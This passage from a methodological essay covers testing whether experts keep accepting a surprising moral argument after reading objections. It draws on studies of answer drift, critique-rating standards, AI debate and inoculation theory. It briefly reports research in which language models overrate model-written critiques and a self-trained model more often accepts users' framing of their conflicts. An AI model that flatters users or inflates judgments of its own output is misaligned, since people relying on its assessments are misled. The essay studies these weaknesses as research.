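The participants were laypeople, and the cases were about knowledge, belief and what names refer to, so the results are only indirect evidence about experts' moral judgments. The participants also reflected alone. Antti Kauppinen, one of the philosophers whose defence Kneer and colleagues were testing, thinks that careful judgment takes dialogue, in which someone varies the examples and draws out implications. Step 4 is closer to that than a 60-second wait is, but these experiments don't show whether it works better.

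They also don't show how well philosophers judge arguments, as opposed to cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite work by Deanna Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students were substantially better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. An expert could be good at noticing that "weight" changes meaning between two premises and still be swayed as easily as anyone else by which version of Ruth's story came first. A researcher who uses several conclusions should therefore give them to each expert in a random order. Half the experts should read first about the forgetful Ruth, and the other half about the Ruth who goes to the concert.

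### Moral answers that change by themselves

People also change their answers when the order and wording stay the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) asked people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants answered three times, 6 to 8 days apart, on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. Each person saw the dilemmas in the same order each time, but with different names for the characters, so that they would be less likely to remember their earlier answers. After exclusions for inattention and dropout, 288 people remained for the first two waves and 241 for the third. Nearly all lived in Britain.

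The correlation between the first and second ratings was .66, where 1 would be perfect. Between the first two waves, 49% of ratings changed, by about two points on average. In 14% of cases the person crossed the midpoint, changing from "should" to "should not" or the other way round. The average crossing covered three and a half points, so these were not just small slips around the middle of the scale. Another 5% of ratings moved onto the midpoint and 6% moved off it. The share of ratings that crossed ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma.

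Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested several explanations:

- **The dilemmas are unusually hard.** Other questionnaires about morality have similar correlations between first and second answers, so these dilemmas don't stand out.
- **People became more confident.** Ratings should then have moved towards the ends of the scale. Among the changes that stayed on one side of the midpoint, only 45% did.
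- **A few erratic people caused most of the changes.** In fact 54% of participants crossed the midpoint on at least one dilemma, and most of those did so on only one or two.
- **People changed their minds for reasons.** This explanation got the most thorough test, and it did badly.

Changes driven by reasons should have lasted, but the odds of changing verdict between the second and third waves were about five times as high for people who had already changed between the first and second. Open-mindedness did not predict who would change. Enjoyment of hard thinking and skill at tricky puzzles had only weak effects, in opposite directions. People who said they had changed their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it accounted for only about 19% of the changed verdicts.

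The study did not test whether mood, tiredness or surroundings caused the instability, and some of it may be measurement error. A researcher running a trial doesn't have to settle this, since instability from either source would look like a reversal.

### Why endorsers drift back

The trial makes the problem worse by following only the people who said yes. Suppose 100 philosophers read the argument about promises. Twenty usually lean towards its conclusion and 80 against it, but on any given day each has a 10% chance of answering the other way.

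On the first day, 18 of the 20 sympathisers and 8 of the 80 sceptics accept the conclusion, making 26 endorsers. A week later the researcher asks those 26 the same question without showing them any objections. About 16 of the 18 sympathisers accept the conclusion again, but only about one of the 8 sceptics does. So about nine of the 26 endorsers, or 35%, have reversed.

This is *regression to the mean*. When a researcher selects people for an extreme or unusual answer, some of them gave it by chance, and their later answers tend to move back towards their usual ones. Overall opinion among the 100 philosophers hasn't changed, because about 9 of the 74 who first said no would now say yes, bringing the total back to 26. The researcher doesn't see these switches because only those who first said yes are measured again.

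The effect is strongest for surprising conclusions. If 80 of the philosophers had leaned towards the conclusion and 20 against, there would have been 74 endorsers, and the same 9 chance reversals would have been only 12% of them. In both versions, 18 of the 100 philosophers would give a different answer the second time, which is fairly close to the 14% that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found. That 14% is a share of all answers, though, so subtracting 14 points from the reversal rate among endorsers would not isolate the effect of the objections.

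### The re-ask control

To measure the drift directly, the researcher randomly assigns endorsers either to read the objections or to join the re-ask control. Both groups answer the same question again after the same interval. If 50% of the first group and 35% of the control group reverse, the objections have raised the reversal rate by about 15 points, not 50. The comparison doesn't show which individuals changed because of an objection, so the researcher still needs the reasons they give at step 5.

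An endorser who answers again after half an hour may remember her first answer and repeat it, while a week gives her time to forget it. A drift rate measured over one interval therefore can't be used for a different one.

Each conclusion also needs its own control. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some of the pairs across ten sessions in two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. On pairs that divided the group, they chose the patient they usually passed over in 12% to 14% of their answers, compared with 1% or less on pairs where almost everyone agreed.

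Haste does not seem to be the cause, because on the divisive pairs people took longer when they went against their usual choice. They were least consistent when they gave the two patients nearly equal priority, judging by all their other answers. Many people who have just accepted a surprising conclusion are probably in a similar position, with a persuasive argument for it and a strong first impression against it.

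Neither of these studies of repeated answers recruited philosophers. Experts may or may not give more stable answers than laypeople, so until someone measures this, the control group has to consist of experts too.

A researcher can also reduce the drift by asking twice before showing any objections and keeping only the experts who accept the conclusion both times. In the invented example, 17 endorsers would remain, and about 14% of them would drop the conclusion when asked a third time, down from 35%. The trial would still need a control to account for this remaining drift.

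### Yes or no, three options, or a probability

The number of reversals depends on how the expert is allowed to answer. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's data, the same ratings give a reversal rate of 14% if only a switch to the opposite side counts, 19% if moving to "neither" also counts, and 49% if any change counts.

The table shows the same effect for six invented experts, who rate the promise conclusion's probability before and after reading the objections. In this example, with only "yes" and "no" as options, they say "yes" above 50%. With three options, they accept the conclusion at 65% or more, reject it at 35% or less, and suspend judgment in between.

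| Expert | Before | After | Yes or no | Three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 85% | survival | survival |
| B | 90% | 55% | survival | reversal (suspends judgment) |
| C | 80% | 45% | reversal | reversal (suspends judgment) |
| D | 75% | 25% | reversal | reversal (rejects) |
| E | 70% | 70% | survival | survival |
| F | 55% | 60% | survival | never an endorser |

Two of six endorsers reverse when the question is yes-or-no, and three of five reverse when it has three options. The format changes who counts as having reversed and also who counts as an endorser, because F would have suspended judgment at the start. Measured by probabilities, four of the six lost some confidence, and the average fell from about 78% to 57%.

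Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest that future studies of stability might offer only two answers, because it is hard to know whether someone one point from the middle of a scale has a view or is undecided. That suits their purpose, but in this test it would hide a change like B's. She lost most of her confidence but would still say "yes" if forced to choose. It would also leave endorsers no way to say they now suspend judgment.

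Probabilities preserve the most information, but researchers need a cut-off to decide what counts as a reversal, and if they pick it after seeing the answers, they can make the result look better or worse. Some philosophers will also object to putting a probability on a moral claim, particularly if they don't think moral claims are true or false. The simplest solution is to use the three options for the main count and then ask each expert how confident she is in her answer.

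## Writing the strongest objections

After the endorsers give their first answers, the researcher must choose which objections to show them. If the objections are weak, it means little that a conclusion survives them, and people and models are both bad at rating their own objections. The researcher therefore needs a standard for rating objections and a way to find strong ones.

### What makes an objection strong

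Cooper and colleagues wrote a detailed standard for rating the critiques in their dataset. Raters give each critique marks from 0 to 1 for several qualities:

- **Centrality:** how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique actually refutes those claims.
- **Correctness:** what share of the critique is true.
- **Clarity:** how precisely a careful reader can pin down what it means. A dense proof can still be perfectly clear.
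- **Dead weight:** how much of it contributes nothing, such as a complaint that the position ignores "nuanced complexities" without naming any.

They also record whether the critique keeps to a single issue, and they give it an overall mark.

Raters often can't tell whether a critique lacks centrality or strength. Suppose a critic says that approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, is bad because it fails an extremely important test. It does fail the test, but the test matters little. One rater might say that the critic attacked something central and barely weakened it (centrality 1, strength 0.1), while another might say that the critic completely refuted something minor (centrality 0.1, strength 1). The product is 0.1 either way, so Cooper and colleagues compare only the products. A product of 0.25 means that a reader who had been fully convinced should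 lose a quarter of her confidence in the position.

Under these rules, a critic who adds nine bad arguments to a good one keeps the same product, though the mark for correctness falls. But an endorser who spots a false statement in an objection may dismiss the rest of it, so a researcher should cut errors and material that adds nothing, even where they don't reduce the objection's strength.

### Objections to the promise argument

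The argument about promises depends on both Premise 1 (the wrong lies in giving the claim too little weight) and Premise 2 (only the forgetter gives it no weight), so refuting either would defeat it. If another argument also supported the conclusion, for instance that being forgotten hurts more, an objection to Premise 2 would matter less.

The objection "Everyone forgets sometimes" is true, clear and brief, but it barely weakens the argument, which doesn't depend on forgetting being rare. Cooper and colleagues call such a point "priced in", meaning anyone who would make the argument already knows it. "Most moral philosophers think deliberate wrongs are worse" is no better an objection, because Cooper and colleagues' rules give appeals to authority no credit for strength.

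A much stronger objection is that failing to think of a claim is different from judging that it has little weight. The Ruth who goes to the concert compares her neighbour's claim with her own evening and gives it 4 when it deserves 10. The Ruth who forgets makes no comparison, so giving her a 0 treats a missing judgment as a judgment that the claim has no weight.

A defender could reply that "weight" only means influence on Ruth's thinking, and that the claim had no influence on the Ruth who forgot. That saves Premise 2 but makes Premise 1 hard to believe. If a falling branch knocked Ruth unconscious on the way to her car, the neighbour's claim would have no influence on her thinking either, so Premise 1 would imply that she wronged him more than if she had gone to the concert, which is absurd. Answering the defender's reply makes the objection much better, because raters mostly have to mark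 a critique against whichever plausible reading of the position it handles worst. The objection is undercutting, since the conclusion might still be true for some other reason.

For a rebutting objection, suppose a friend mistakenly tells the neighbour that Ruth forgot, and the neighbour later learns that she remembered and went to the concert. If forgetting were the greater wrong, he should be somewhat relieved, since she wronged him less than he thought. Most people would expect him to feel worse. The conclusion is only that forgetting *can* be worse, so one such case doesn't refute it. The objector also has to give a general reason, perhaps that knowingly setting aside someone's claim adds a wrong and never removes one.

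The table gives made-up marks for these objections and for one from somebody who thinks the wrong is leaving the neighbour without a lift.

| Objection | Centrality | Strength | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone forgets sometimes | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Most moral philosophers disagree | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The neighbour loses his lift either way | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Learning that Ruth remembered would be worse news | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
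| Not thinking of a claim isn't judging it light | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

### How far raters agree

Real raters would disagree about some of these marks. To find out how much, Cooper and colleagues had four people separately rate the same 52 critiques and two more rate some of them. The raters then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. They were told to change a mark only for a reason, not just because others disagreed.

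On a measure that combines the different marks, the raters' first marks were typically 0.08 to 0.13 away from the average they eventually reached, and their final marks were 0.06 to 0.07 away. GPT-5, the best of the 2025 models tested, was 0.17 away. The figures for the first marks are the better guide to what a researcher would get from philosophers, who are unlikely to spend a working day reconciling their marks. The raters were also collaborators, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have agreed less.

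Raters who held opposite views about one critique's conclusion still came to agree closely about its strength, which is the most encouraging detail for this test. Most large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently, and discussion resolved nearly all of them.

Objections that rely on intuition were harder to assess. One position was that poverty doesn't make people unfree, because only interference by others can do that. A critic compared someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and said it was odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Raters gave this critique overall marks from 0.35 to 0.78, depending partly on how compelling they found the comparison. The rebutting objection about Ruth's neighbour relies on a similar intuition, so a researcher should expect a similar spread and use several raters.

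### Can a model do the rating?

Claude Opus 4 gave a high mark to the failed objection to the "is" and "ought" argument. It identified the premise about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs as grammatically descriptive, but then concluded that the premise contained a hidden "ought" and praised the critic's insight. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong answer without much thought. Switching on the models' "thinking" modes made little difference overall, but showing them worked examples prevented some of the mistakes.

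Newer models are better at ranking critiques. On one measure of how badly a model misorders pairs of critiques, random guessing scores 0.173 and Opus 4 scored 0.099. In a small test in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the later Opus 4.8 scored 0.050 on the same measure, though with different critiques. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset had grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 positions by August 2026. The index combines this dataset with tests of logical consistency and decision theory. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91.

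The score for rating arguments is the correlation between a model's overall marks and the experts' average marks, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Even a perfect rater would score below 100 because the human marks are noisy, and the dataset's creators estimate a ceiling of about 85.

Models also seem to be too generous to writing like their own. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* looked at critiques that an expert had marked 0.1 or lower. Before training on expert marks, the open model Qwen 3.6-27B gave at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it gave none of them such a high mark. Style may not explain the whole gap, because the dataset's creators had deliberately collected some model-written critiques that fooled other AI judges.

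### People or models as opponents

Human opponents have an advantage if they have spent years thinking about why the conclusion is wrong. In the original dataset, Cooper and colleagues almost always rated the long critiques they wrote themselves as strong, while the model-written ones were disproportionately weak. These ratings aren't a fair comparison of who writes better objections, because Cooper and colleagues were rating their own work. They also picked many of the model-written critiques because AI judges had disagreed about them or overrated them. They did notice, though, that model-written critiques sometimes contained a good point, apparently by accident, followed by a sentence that got the point wrong.

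Drucker and Mahowald (2026) make a more direct comparison in *The Counterexample Game*. They had Claude Opus 4.5 propose counterexamples to definitions of ordinary concepts, such as "A game is an activity done for fun." Five people with training in philosophy or linguistics judged 60 of these counterexamples and accepted 32% on average, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60%. The person was stricter in 96 of the 108 cases where a person and the model disagreed. In one counterexample, children play make-believe without any rules. Four of the five people said this wasn't a game, while Opus appealed to what developmental psychologists and game theorists supposedly think.

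The people didn't agree closely with one another either, so their 32% is only a rough measure of quality. Still, if a model both writes and approves the objections, philosophers would probably reject many of them.

Zhu and Lazar (2026) report in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that models' lists of relevant considerations matched philosophers' lists much more closely than the models' essays on the same cases did. It therefore makes sense to ask the model writing the objections to list possible ones before it writes any of them out in full.

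Across 100 cases and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar also found 5,748 considerations that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's. Having more considerations doesn't necessarily mean having better ones, but the philosophers listed enough that the models missed to justify recruiting human opponents as well.

### The same model as its own opponent

Asking the model that wrote the argument to attack it is the easiest option, but the model may miss its own errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from someone else. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The tests used tasks such as mathematics, where errors are easier to identify than in ethics. A researcher who has only one model should at least start a new conversation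 and present the argument as somebody else's.

Training a model on its own judgments of which arguments are good may not help. In the October 2026 study *Consistency Is Not Validity*, Google DeepMind researchers had a small model judge its own moral arguments. The model came to use "must" and "should" more often, and words of concession such as "though" less often.

The model became more decisive after training. In ambiguous cases, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy in choosing the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. When people asked for advice about personal conflicts, it sided with them about as often as before and accepted their framing of the problem slightly more often (7.5% of posts, up from 5.2%).

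The last result is especially worrying when a model writes the objections. The best objection to the promise argument challenges the framing by denying that a forgotten claim has a weight at all. A model that accepts the framing might argue at length about whether Ruth's weight should be 4 or 5. The researchers never used an independent judge in training, so they can't say whether self-judging caused the problem or whether any reward for argument quality would have caused it too.

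### How different models share a blind spot

Using a different model to write the objections avoids the trouble models have with their own output, but both models may have learned from much the same text. If most of the passages about promises in that text concern the promiser's attitude, both models may write objections about contempt and inattention and omit the objection that the wrong lies in the missed lift.

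Suppose each of two models misses the best objection to 30% of arguments. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss it for only 9% of arguments. But if they miss these objections because such objections rarely appear in their training text, both could miss them for the same 30% of arguments, and adding the second model would not help.

There is evidence that different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. This happened more often when the models shared a developer or base architecture. Accurate models also shared more errors, so the two best models available may have similar blind spots.

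*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, which the paper tentatively attributes to overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architecture. Some of that correlation would appear between any forecasters, because an event that nobody expected makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Neither study tested whether models overlook the same objections, but they very likely do sometimes.

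The same risk applies to panels of AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), seven AI judges discussed which of two factual statements was true. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority switched to the correct answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels of mixed models, correct minorities gave up their answer 11.1% of the time and mistaken minorities corrected theirs 27.8% of the time. Researchers who use models to help rate objections should therefore use several different ones.

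### A procedure for collecting objections

The following procedure combines methods from these studies. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. Generate many objections. The researcher should first write out the premises and, separately, the claim that they support the conclusion, as Clay's Pensatura system does. Writers can then attack each premise, the step from the premises to the conclusion, or the conclusion itself. They should include philosophers who reject the conclusion, at least one of whom also rejects the assumptions behind the argument, and models from two or more developers.

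2. Remove duplicates. Zhu and Lazar used software to turn each consideration into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and treated two as the same if their similarity was above 0.70. They added a check by a language model because such software is not very sensitive to moral distinctions. "She never thought of the claim" and "she thought nothing of the claim" might look almost identical to it, yet the best objection to the promise argument depends on the difference. A person should therefore approve every merger.

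3. Have opponents of the conclusion rate what remains, without knowing who wrote it. Removing names isn't enough, since Cooper and colleagues found that raters could often recognise a model's style, so an editor should put all the objections into similar prose. Short ratings took their raters about 5 to 15 minutes. At 10 minutes each, three people rating 30 objections would need 15 hours between them. A model could help by making a first pass. Cooper and colleagues found that a model rated new arguments fairly accurately if it first saw the ratings of existing arguments against the same position.

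4. Ask defenders of the argument whether each objection describes it correctly. "The argument says that forgetting is always worse" is a misdescription, because the conclusion says only that it can be. Defenders should be able to correct mistakes like this but not veto an objection for being unfair or too strong. Neither they nor the raters should serve as endorsers in the trial.

5. Stop according to a rule set in advance. For example, the researcher might stop when two batches of ten, one from people and one from models, produce no new objection with a product above 0.5.

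Drucker and Mahowald's results support having such a rule. By Opus 4.5's own generous standard, 69% of its first counterexamples were valid, but only 17% to 30% of those from the sixth round onwards were. Showing the model all the earlier rounds made no difference. However, another instance of the model repaired the definition after every round, whereas the argument in this test stays fixed, so good objections might run out earlier or later than they did there. If only one kind of writer supplies the last few batches, the rule may be met just because that kind of writer has run out of ideas.

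The researcher then chooses four or five objections with high products, including at least one undercutting objection, one rebutting objection, and one that rejects the argument's assumptions. The researcher also notes which of them the original argument already answers, because endorsers may be more resistant to those.

### One objection or a debate

The researcher must also decide whether to allow replies to the objections. Research on AI debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them, offers some guidance. These studies usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer.

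In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. They were more accurate and made fewer harmful changes of mind after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. A single adviser also increased people's confidence when they were wrong. Among people with mainstream views who kept a wrong answer, confidence rose by 20.0% with one adviser and 9.9% with a debate.

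Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern with questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Roughly half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Each side of a debate wrote three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single adviser. The debate group happened to start lower, so part of its gain may be regression to the mean. Its final accuracy was also not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

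These results give some support to showing objections at all. When an endorser first accepts a conclusion, she has heard only one side, like someone with a single adviser, and the objections present the other side. But both studies used factual questions with known answers and judges who were not experts. It isn't clear that debate would help moral philosophers as much, or how to measure whether it did.

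Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time, because earlier experiments had found that judges could favour whoever spoke second. In this test, the objections always come second, so some endorsers may reverse simply because the critic had the last word.

Letting the argument's author reply would correct this, but it would also change what the test measures. An endorser who sees only the objections has to find her own answers, so she may change her mind because she couldn't think of a reply that the author would have given at once. If she sees the author's reply, the result depends more on the argument and less on her understanding of it. She may also side with whoever writes better.

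A researcher can get both kinds of evidence by asking endorsers whether they still accept the conclusion after they read only the objections, and again after they read a reply and an equally long response to it. Endorsers should answer privately each time. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, group discussion after a debate barely changed people's accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after), while combining private answers in a confidence-weighted vote produced the highest accuracy, 65.3%.

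Models cannot yet safely replace the human judges. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models could often answer correctly before reading the debate, and no judge of a surprising moral conclusion can be sure of starting with the right answer.

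## How earlier exposure to objections builds resistance

Philosophers who defend a surprising conclusion usually answer a few objections, such as "Everyone forgets sometimes" in the promise argument. The evidence that such replies can make readers more resistant to better objections goes back to experiments the psychologist William McGuire ran in the early 1960s.

### McGuire's experiments

McGuire worked with *cultural truisms*, beliefs that nearly everyone in a society shares and nobody questions, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He thought these beliefs were easy to weaken because people who had never heard an objection to them had never practised answering one and saw no need to. He compared such people to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who easily falls ill.

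In the first experiment, McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis had students read objections to a truism together with answers to them. A few days later, the students read a strong attack on the truism. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) reports that they kept more of their belief than students who had read only supporting arguments or nothing beforehand.

McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, then compared several kinds of defence. He recruited 168 psychology students and used four truisms about health, including the claim that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. The students thought they were taking a test of analytic thinking, and underlined the main point of each paragraph they read. The messages were about 600 words long and came in three kinds:

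- A *supportive* message gave two reasons for the belief.
- A *refutational* message described two objections and answered them.
- An attack developed two objections at length, for example that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities. Sometimes the refutational message had already answered these objections, and sometimes they were new.

Some students read the defence before the attack and others read it after, all within one two-hour session. They then rated each belief on a 15-point scale. Belief averaged 12.44 among students who had read nothing about a truism and 9.94 among those who had read only an attack. The table gives the averages for students who read both an attack and a defence.

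| Defence | Before the attack, same objections | Before the attack, new objections | After the attack, same objections | After the attack, new objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive only | n/a | 10.54 | n/a | 10.42 |
| Refutational only | 12.16 | 9.96 | 12.31 | 9.62 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 | 12.19 | 11.66 |

Students who had read answers to the objections used in the attack lost almost none of their belief. When the attack used new objections, having read answers to other objections made almost no difference (9.96, against 9.94 with no defence). Supportive messages did little by themselves, but adding them to the answered objections raised belief after an attack using new objections to 11.25. McGuire's explanation was that students learned from the answered objections that their belief needed defending, and the supportive messages gave them material to defend it with.

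Some of these averages come from only 24 ratings, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The gap between old and new objections is much larger.

### What later studies found

Compton, Jackson and Dimmock (2016), in *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion*, describe the two standard parts of an inoculating message. *Threat* is the reader's recognition that her belief is open to attack, which a writer can produce with an explicit warning. *Refutational preemption* means raising particular objections and answering them. In a *passive* defence the writer gives the reader the answers, and in an *active* one she works them out herself.

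John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled 54 tests of inoculation in a 2010 meta-analysis, excluding McGuire's experiments because he had reported too few statistics. Based on the effect sizes that Fransen and colleagues quote, inoculation produced more resistance to persuasion than supportive messages did, by about 0.2 standard deviations, and more than no message did, by about 0.4. If half of the people who accept a conclusion would otherwise abandon it after seeing the objections, and their confidence follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.4 would reduce that share to about a third of the group.

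Other results in the meta-analysis fit McGuire's account less well. Refuting objections that differed from those in the later attack protected people as well as refuting the same ones. McGuire's two earlier experiments also found protection against new objections, but both left days between the defence and the attack, and he suspected that people need that time to think of supporting arguments. Banas and Rains, however, found about equal resistance after no delay and after a moderate one, with a decline after two weeks. The meta-analysis is the safer guide because it covers many more people and topics, but McGuire's table is a reason not to count on protection against new objections in a single sitting.

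Inoculation seems to work, though psychologists are less sure why. Threat is supposed to motivate the reader to defend her belief, but Banas and Rains found no significant increase in resistance as threat increased. *Re-examining the effect of inoculation messages on anti-vaccine conspiracy attitudes* points out that a later experiment by Banas and colleagues on anti-vaccine conspiracy theories also produced resistance without raising this motivation.

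Fransen, Rains and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities. The students read an inoculating message, a supportive message or nothing, then read the attack two to seven days later. Their belief fell by 1.40 points after inoculation, 2.40 after a supportive message and 2.22 after no message, so inoculation reduced the fall by over a third compared with no message. For the value of investing in education, belief fell by 1.74 points with inoculation and 3.04 with no message. For the benefits of antibiotics, the falls were 1.06 and 1.40, a difference that could be due to chance. The antibiotics messages were McGuire's originals, which students may have found unconvincing after sixty years.

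### Inoculation by accident

Compton (2012), in *Unintended inoculation in broadcast news*, asked whether news programmes unintentionally inoculate viewers by following each point with a counterpoint, so that viewers become more fixed in their positions instead of better informed. A philosopher who answers objections only to be thorough might have the same effect on readers.

Suppose two authors defend the promise conclusion with the same premises, but only the second answers the objections that everyone forgets sometimes and that most moral philosophers disagree. These replies add no support for the premises, and neither deals with the strongest objection, that failing to think of a claim differs from judging it to have no weight. If more of the second author's endorsers still accept the conclusion after step 4, a researcher might mistakenly infer that the second argument is better.

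The same thing can happen during step 4. An endorser who has dismissed three objections may read the fourth expecting to dismiss it too. If the researcher runs a second round of objections a week later, the first round may have prepared the endorser to resist it.

A researcher can also inoculate an endorser by asking her at step 3 to think of some objections and explain why they fail, because in answering she builds an active defence. Banas and Rains found that active and passive defences both work. Leaving questions about objections until step 5 is safer.

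### Is the resistance reasonable?

Inoculation need not be a fault in the endorser. If she has learned a good reply to an objection, that objection should no longer move her. A philosopher who knows that the argument doesn't depend on forgetting being rare is right to keep her view when somebody tells her that forgetting is common.

Her resistance is harder to defend when the objection is new and she can't answer it. What she learned about how often people forget is irrelevant to whether failing to think of something counts as giving it zero weight. If she is now less open to that objection than before, she has become more stubborn without learning anything that helps her judge it.

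A more favourable possibility is that the earlier exchange made her think harder about the argument, and that she found her own reply to the new objection. This is close to McGuire's explanation of why inoculation sometimes protects against objections that nobody has yet answered.

But some resistance doesn't seem to come from thinking of replies. *Inoculation Theory and Affect* (Compton, Ivanov and Hester, 2022) reviews several studies in which inoculation increased resistance, apparently without threat or counterarguing. In one, messages designed to make people happy produced the most resistance, and the researchers had no obvious theoretical explanation. In another experiment, Miller and colleagues strengthened resistance with wording that provoked people's dislike of being told what to think. The wording also made people angrier at the source of the attack, but that anger is no reason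 to think the source is wrong.

McGuire's experiment also shows that the effect depends little on truth. He wrote the messages as propaganda, without regard to the evidence, and told the students so afterwards. One of the truisms was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year. A student who resisted the attack on that belief would have kept believing advice that doctors no longer give.

An endorser might reply that she has good reason to distrust the new objection even though she can't answer it. Critics have attacked the argument several times and failed each time, so this attack will probably fail too. Similarly, an engineer is right to think that a new design for a perpetual motion machine has a flaw, even if he can't immediately find it.

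How much this reply helps her depends on how often objections to bad arguments fail. Suppose she starts out thinking the promise argument is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and she can answer 90% of serious objections to sound arguments and 60% of serious objections to unsound ones. Each objection she answers then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (0.9 divided by 0.6). If the objections are independent, answering three raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to 77%. But a fourth that she can't answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 (0.1 divided by 0.4) and lowers the probability to 46%. She should then probably suspend judgment.

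She is in a worse position if the argument's author chose the three objections. Authors tend to pick objections they can answer, so she would have seen three successful replies whether or not the argument was sound. Her confidence would therefore stay at 50% after those replies, then fall to 20% after the unanswered objection. The engineer's confidence rests on a large body of physics and on failed designs by people who badly wanted them to work, while a new moral argument has no such record.

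To get some evidence about which kind of resistance endorsers have, a researcher can ask them at step 5 to answer the strongest objection in writing. Raters who don't know what each endorser read earlier can then mark the answers. If endorsers who saw prior replies keep accepting the conclusion more often and also write better answers, they have probably learned something. If their answers are no better, the researcher should give less weight to the fact that more of them still accept the conclusion.

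### A new belief is not a truism

The promise conclusion is close to the opposite of a truism. People have usually held a truism for years and assume that everybody agrees with them. The endorser may have accepted the promise conclusion ten minutes ago, against her first impression, knowing that most people would reject it. She doesn't need an inoculating message to learn that her belief is open to attack.

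McGuire doubted that all his results would extend to beliefs that people already know are controversial. He expected people who hold such beliefs to make better use of supportive messages, and perhaps to avoid refutational ones because these remind them of the case against the belief. If he was right, giving more reasons for the promise conclusion might protect it just as well as answering objections.

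Researchers have applied inoculation to disputed subjects, including abortion, animal testing and the legalisation of marijuana. But an endorser also differs from most participants in those studies because she didn't hold the belief before the experiment began. *Beyond Simple Inoculation* (Ivanov, Rains and colleagues, 2017) reports the closest match, an experiment with 282 people who were neutral about a position or opposed to it. Inoculating and supportive messages both moved them towards the position and protected the new attitude from a later attack, but inoculating messages did better overall. Inoculating messages can therefore help to create a belief as well as defend it, as a philosophical argument with built-in replies would do.

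Philosophers might still react differently. They are used to hearing objections, so one more weak objection and its answer may add little to their resistance. But they are also practised at inventing replies, and a hint that critics are coming may be enough to make them start preparing some. None of the inoculation experiments described here used professional philosophers, so a researcher can't assume that the effect will disappear or that it will be as large as it is in students.

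### Testing the effect of prior replies

The simplest way to find out is to write two versions of the argument, one with replies to a few objections and one without, and randomly assign experts to read one of them. The version without replies should include neutral material, such as a longer description of Ruth's case, so both are the same length.

This design has a trap, because the replies can also affect who becomes an endorser. Suppose 100 experts read each version:

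| Version | Accept at step 3 | Still accept at step 5 | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without replies | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| With replies | 20 | 14 | 70% |

Endorsers who saw the replies seem more resistant, but this may be only because mentioning objections deterred some people from accepting the conclusion at step 3 who would otherwise have accepted it and then dropped it at step 5. That would explain why almost the same number of experts hold the conclusion at the end.

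The experiments suggest that this could happen. Among McGuire's students who read a defence but no attack, belief averaged 11.30 after a refutational message and 13.48 after a supportive one. Fransen and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction (12.91 and 13.38), even after asking students to give their own opinion regardless of what they had read. They recommend measuring belief before the inoculating message, after it and after the attack, as steps 1, 3 and 5 already do.

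For each version of the argument, a researcher should report the share of all readers who accept the conclusion at the end, as well as the share of initial endorsers who still do. To isolate the effect on resistance, she can give everyone the argument without replies, record who endorses it, and only then randomly assign the endorsers to read either the replies or a neutral passage. Both groups would then have accepted the same argument.

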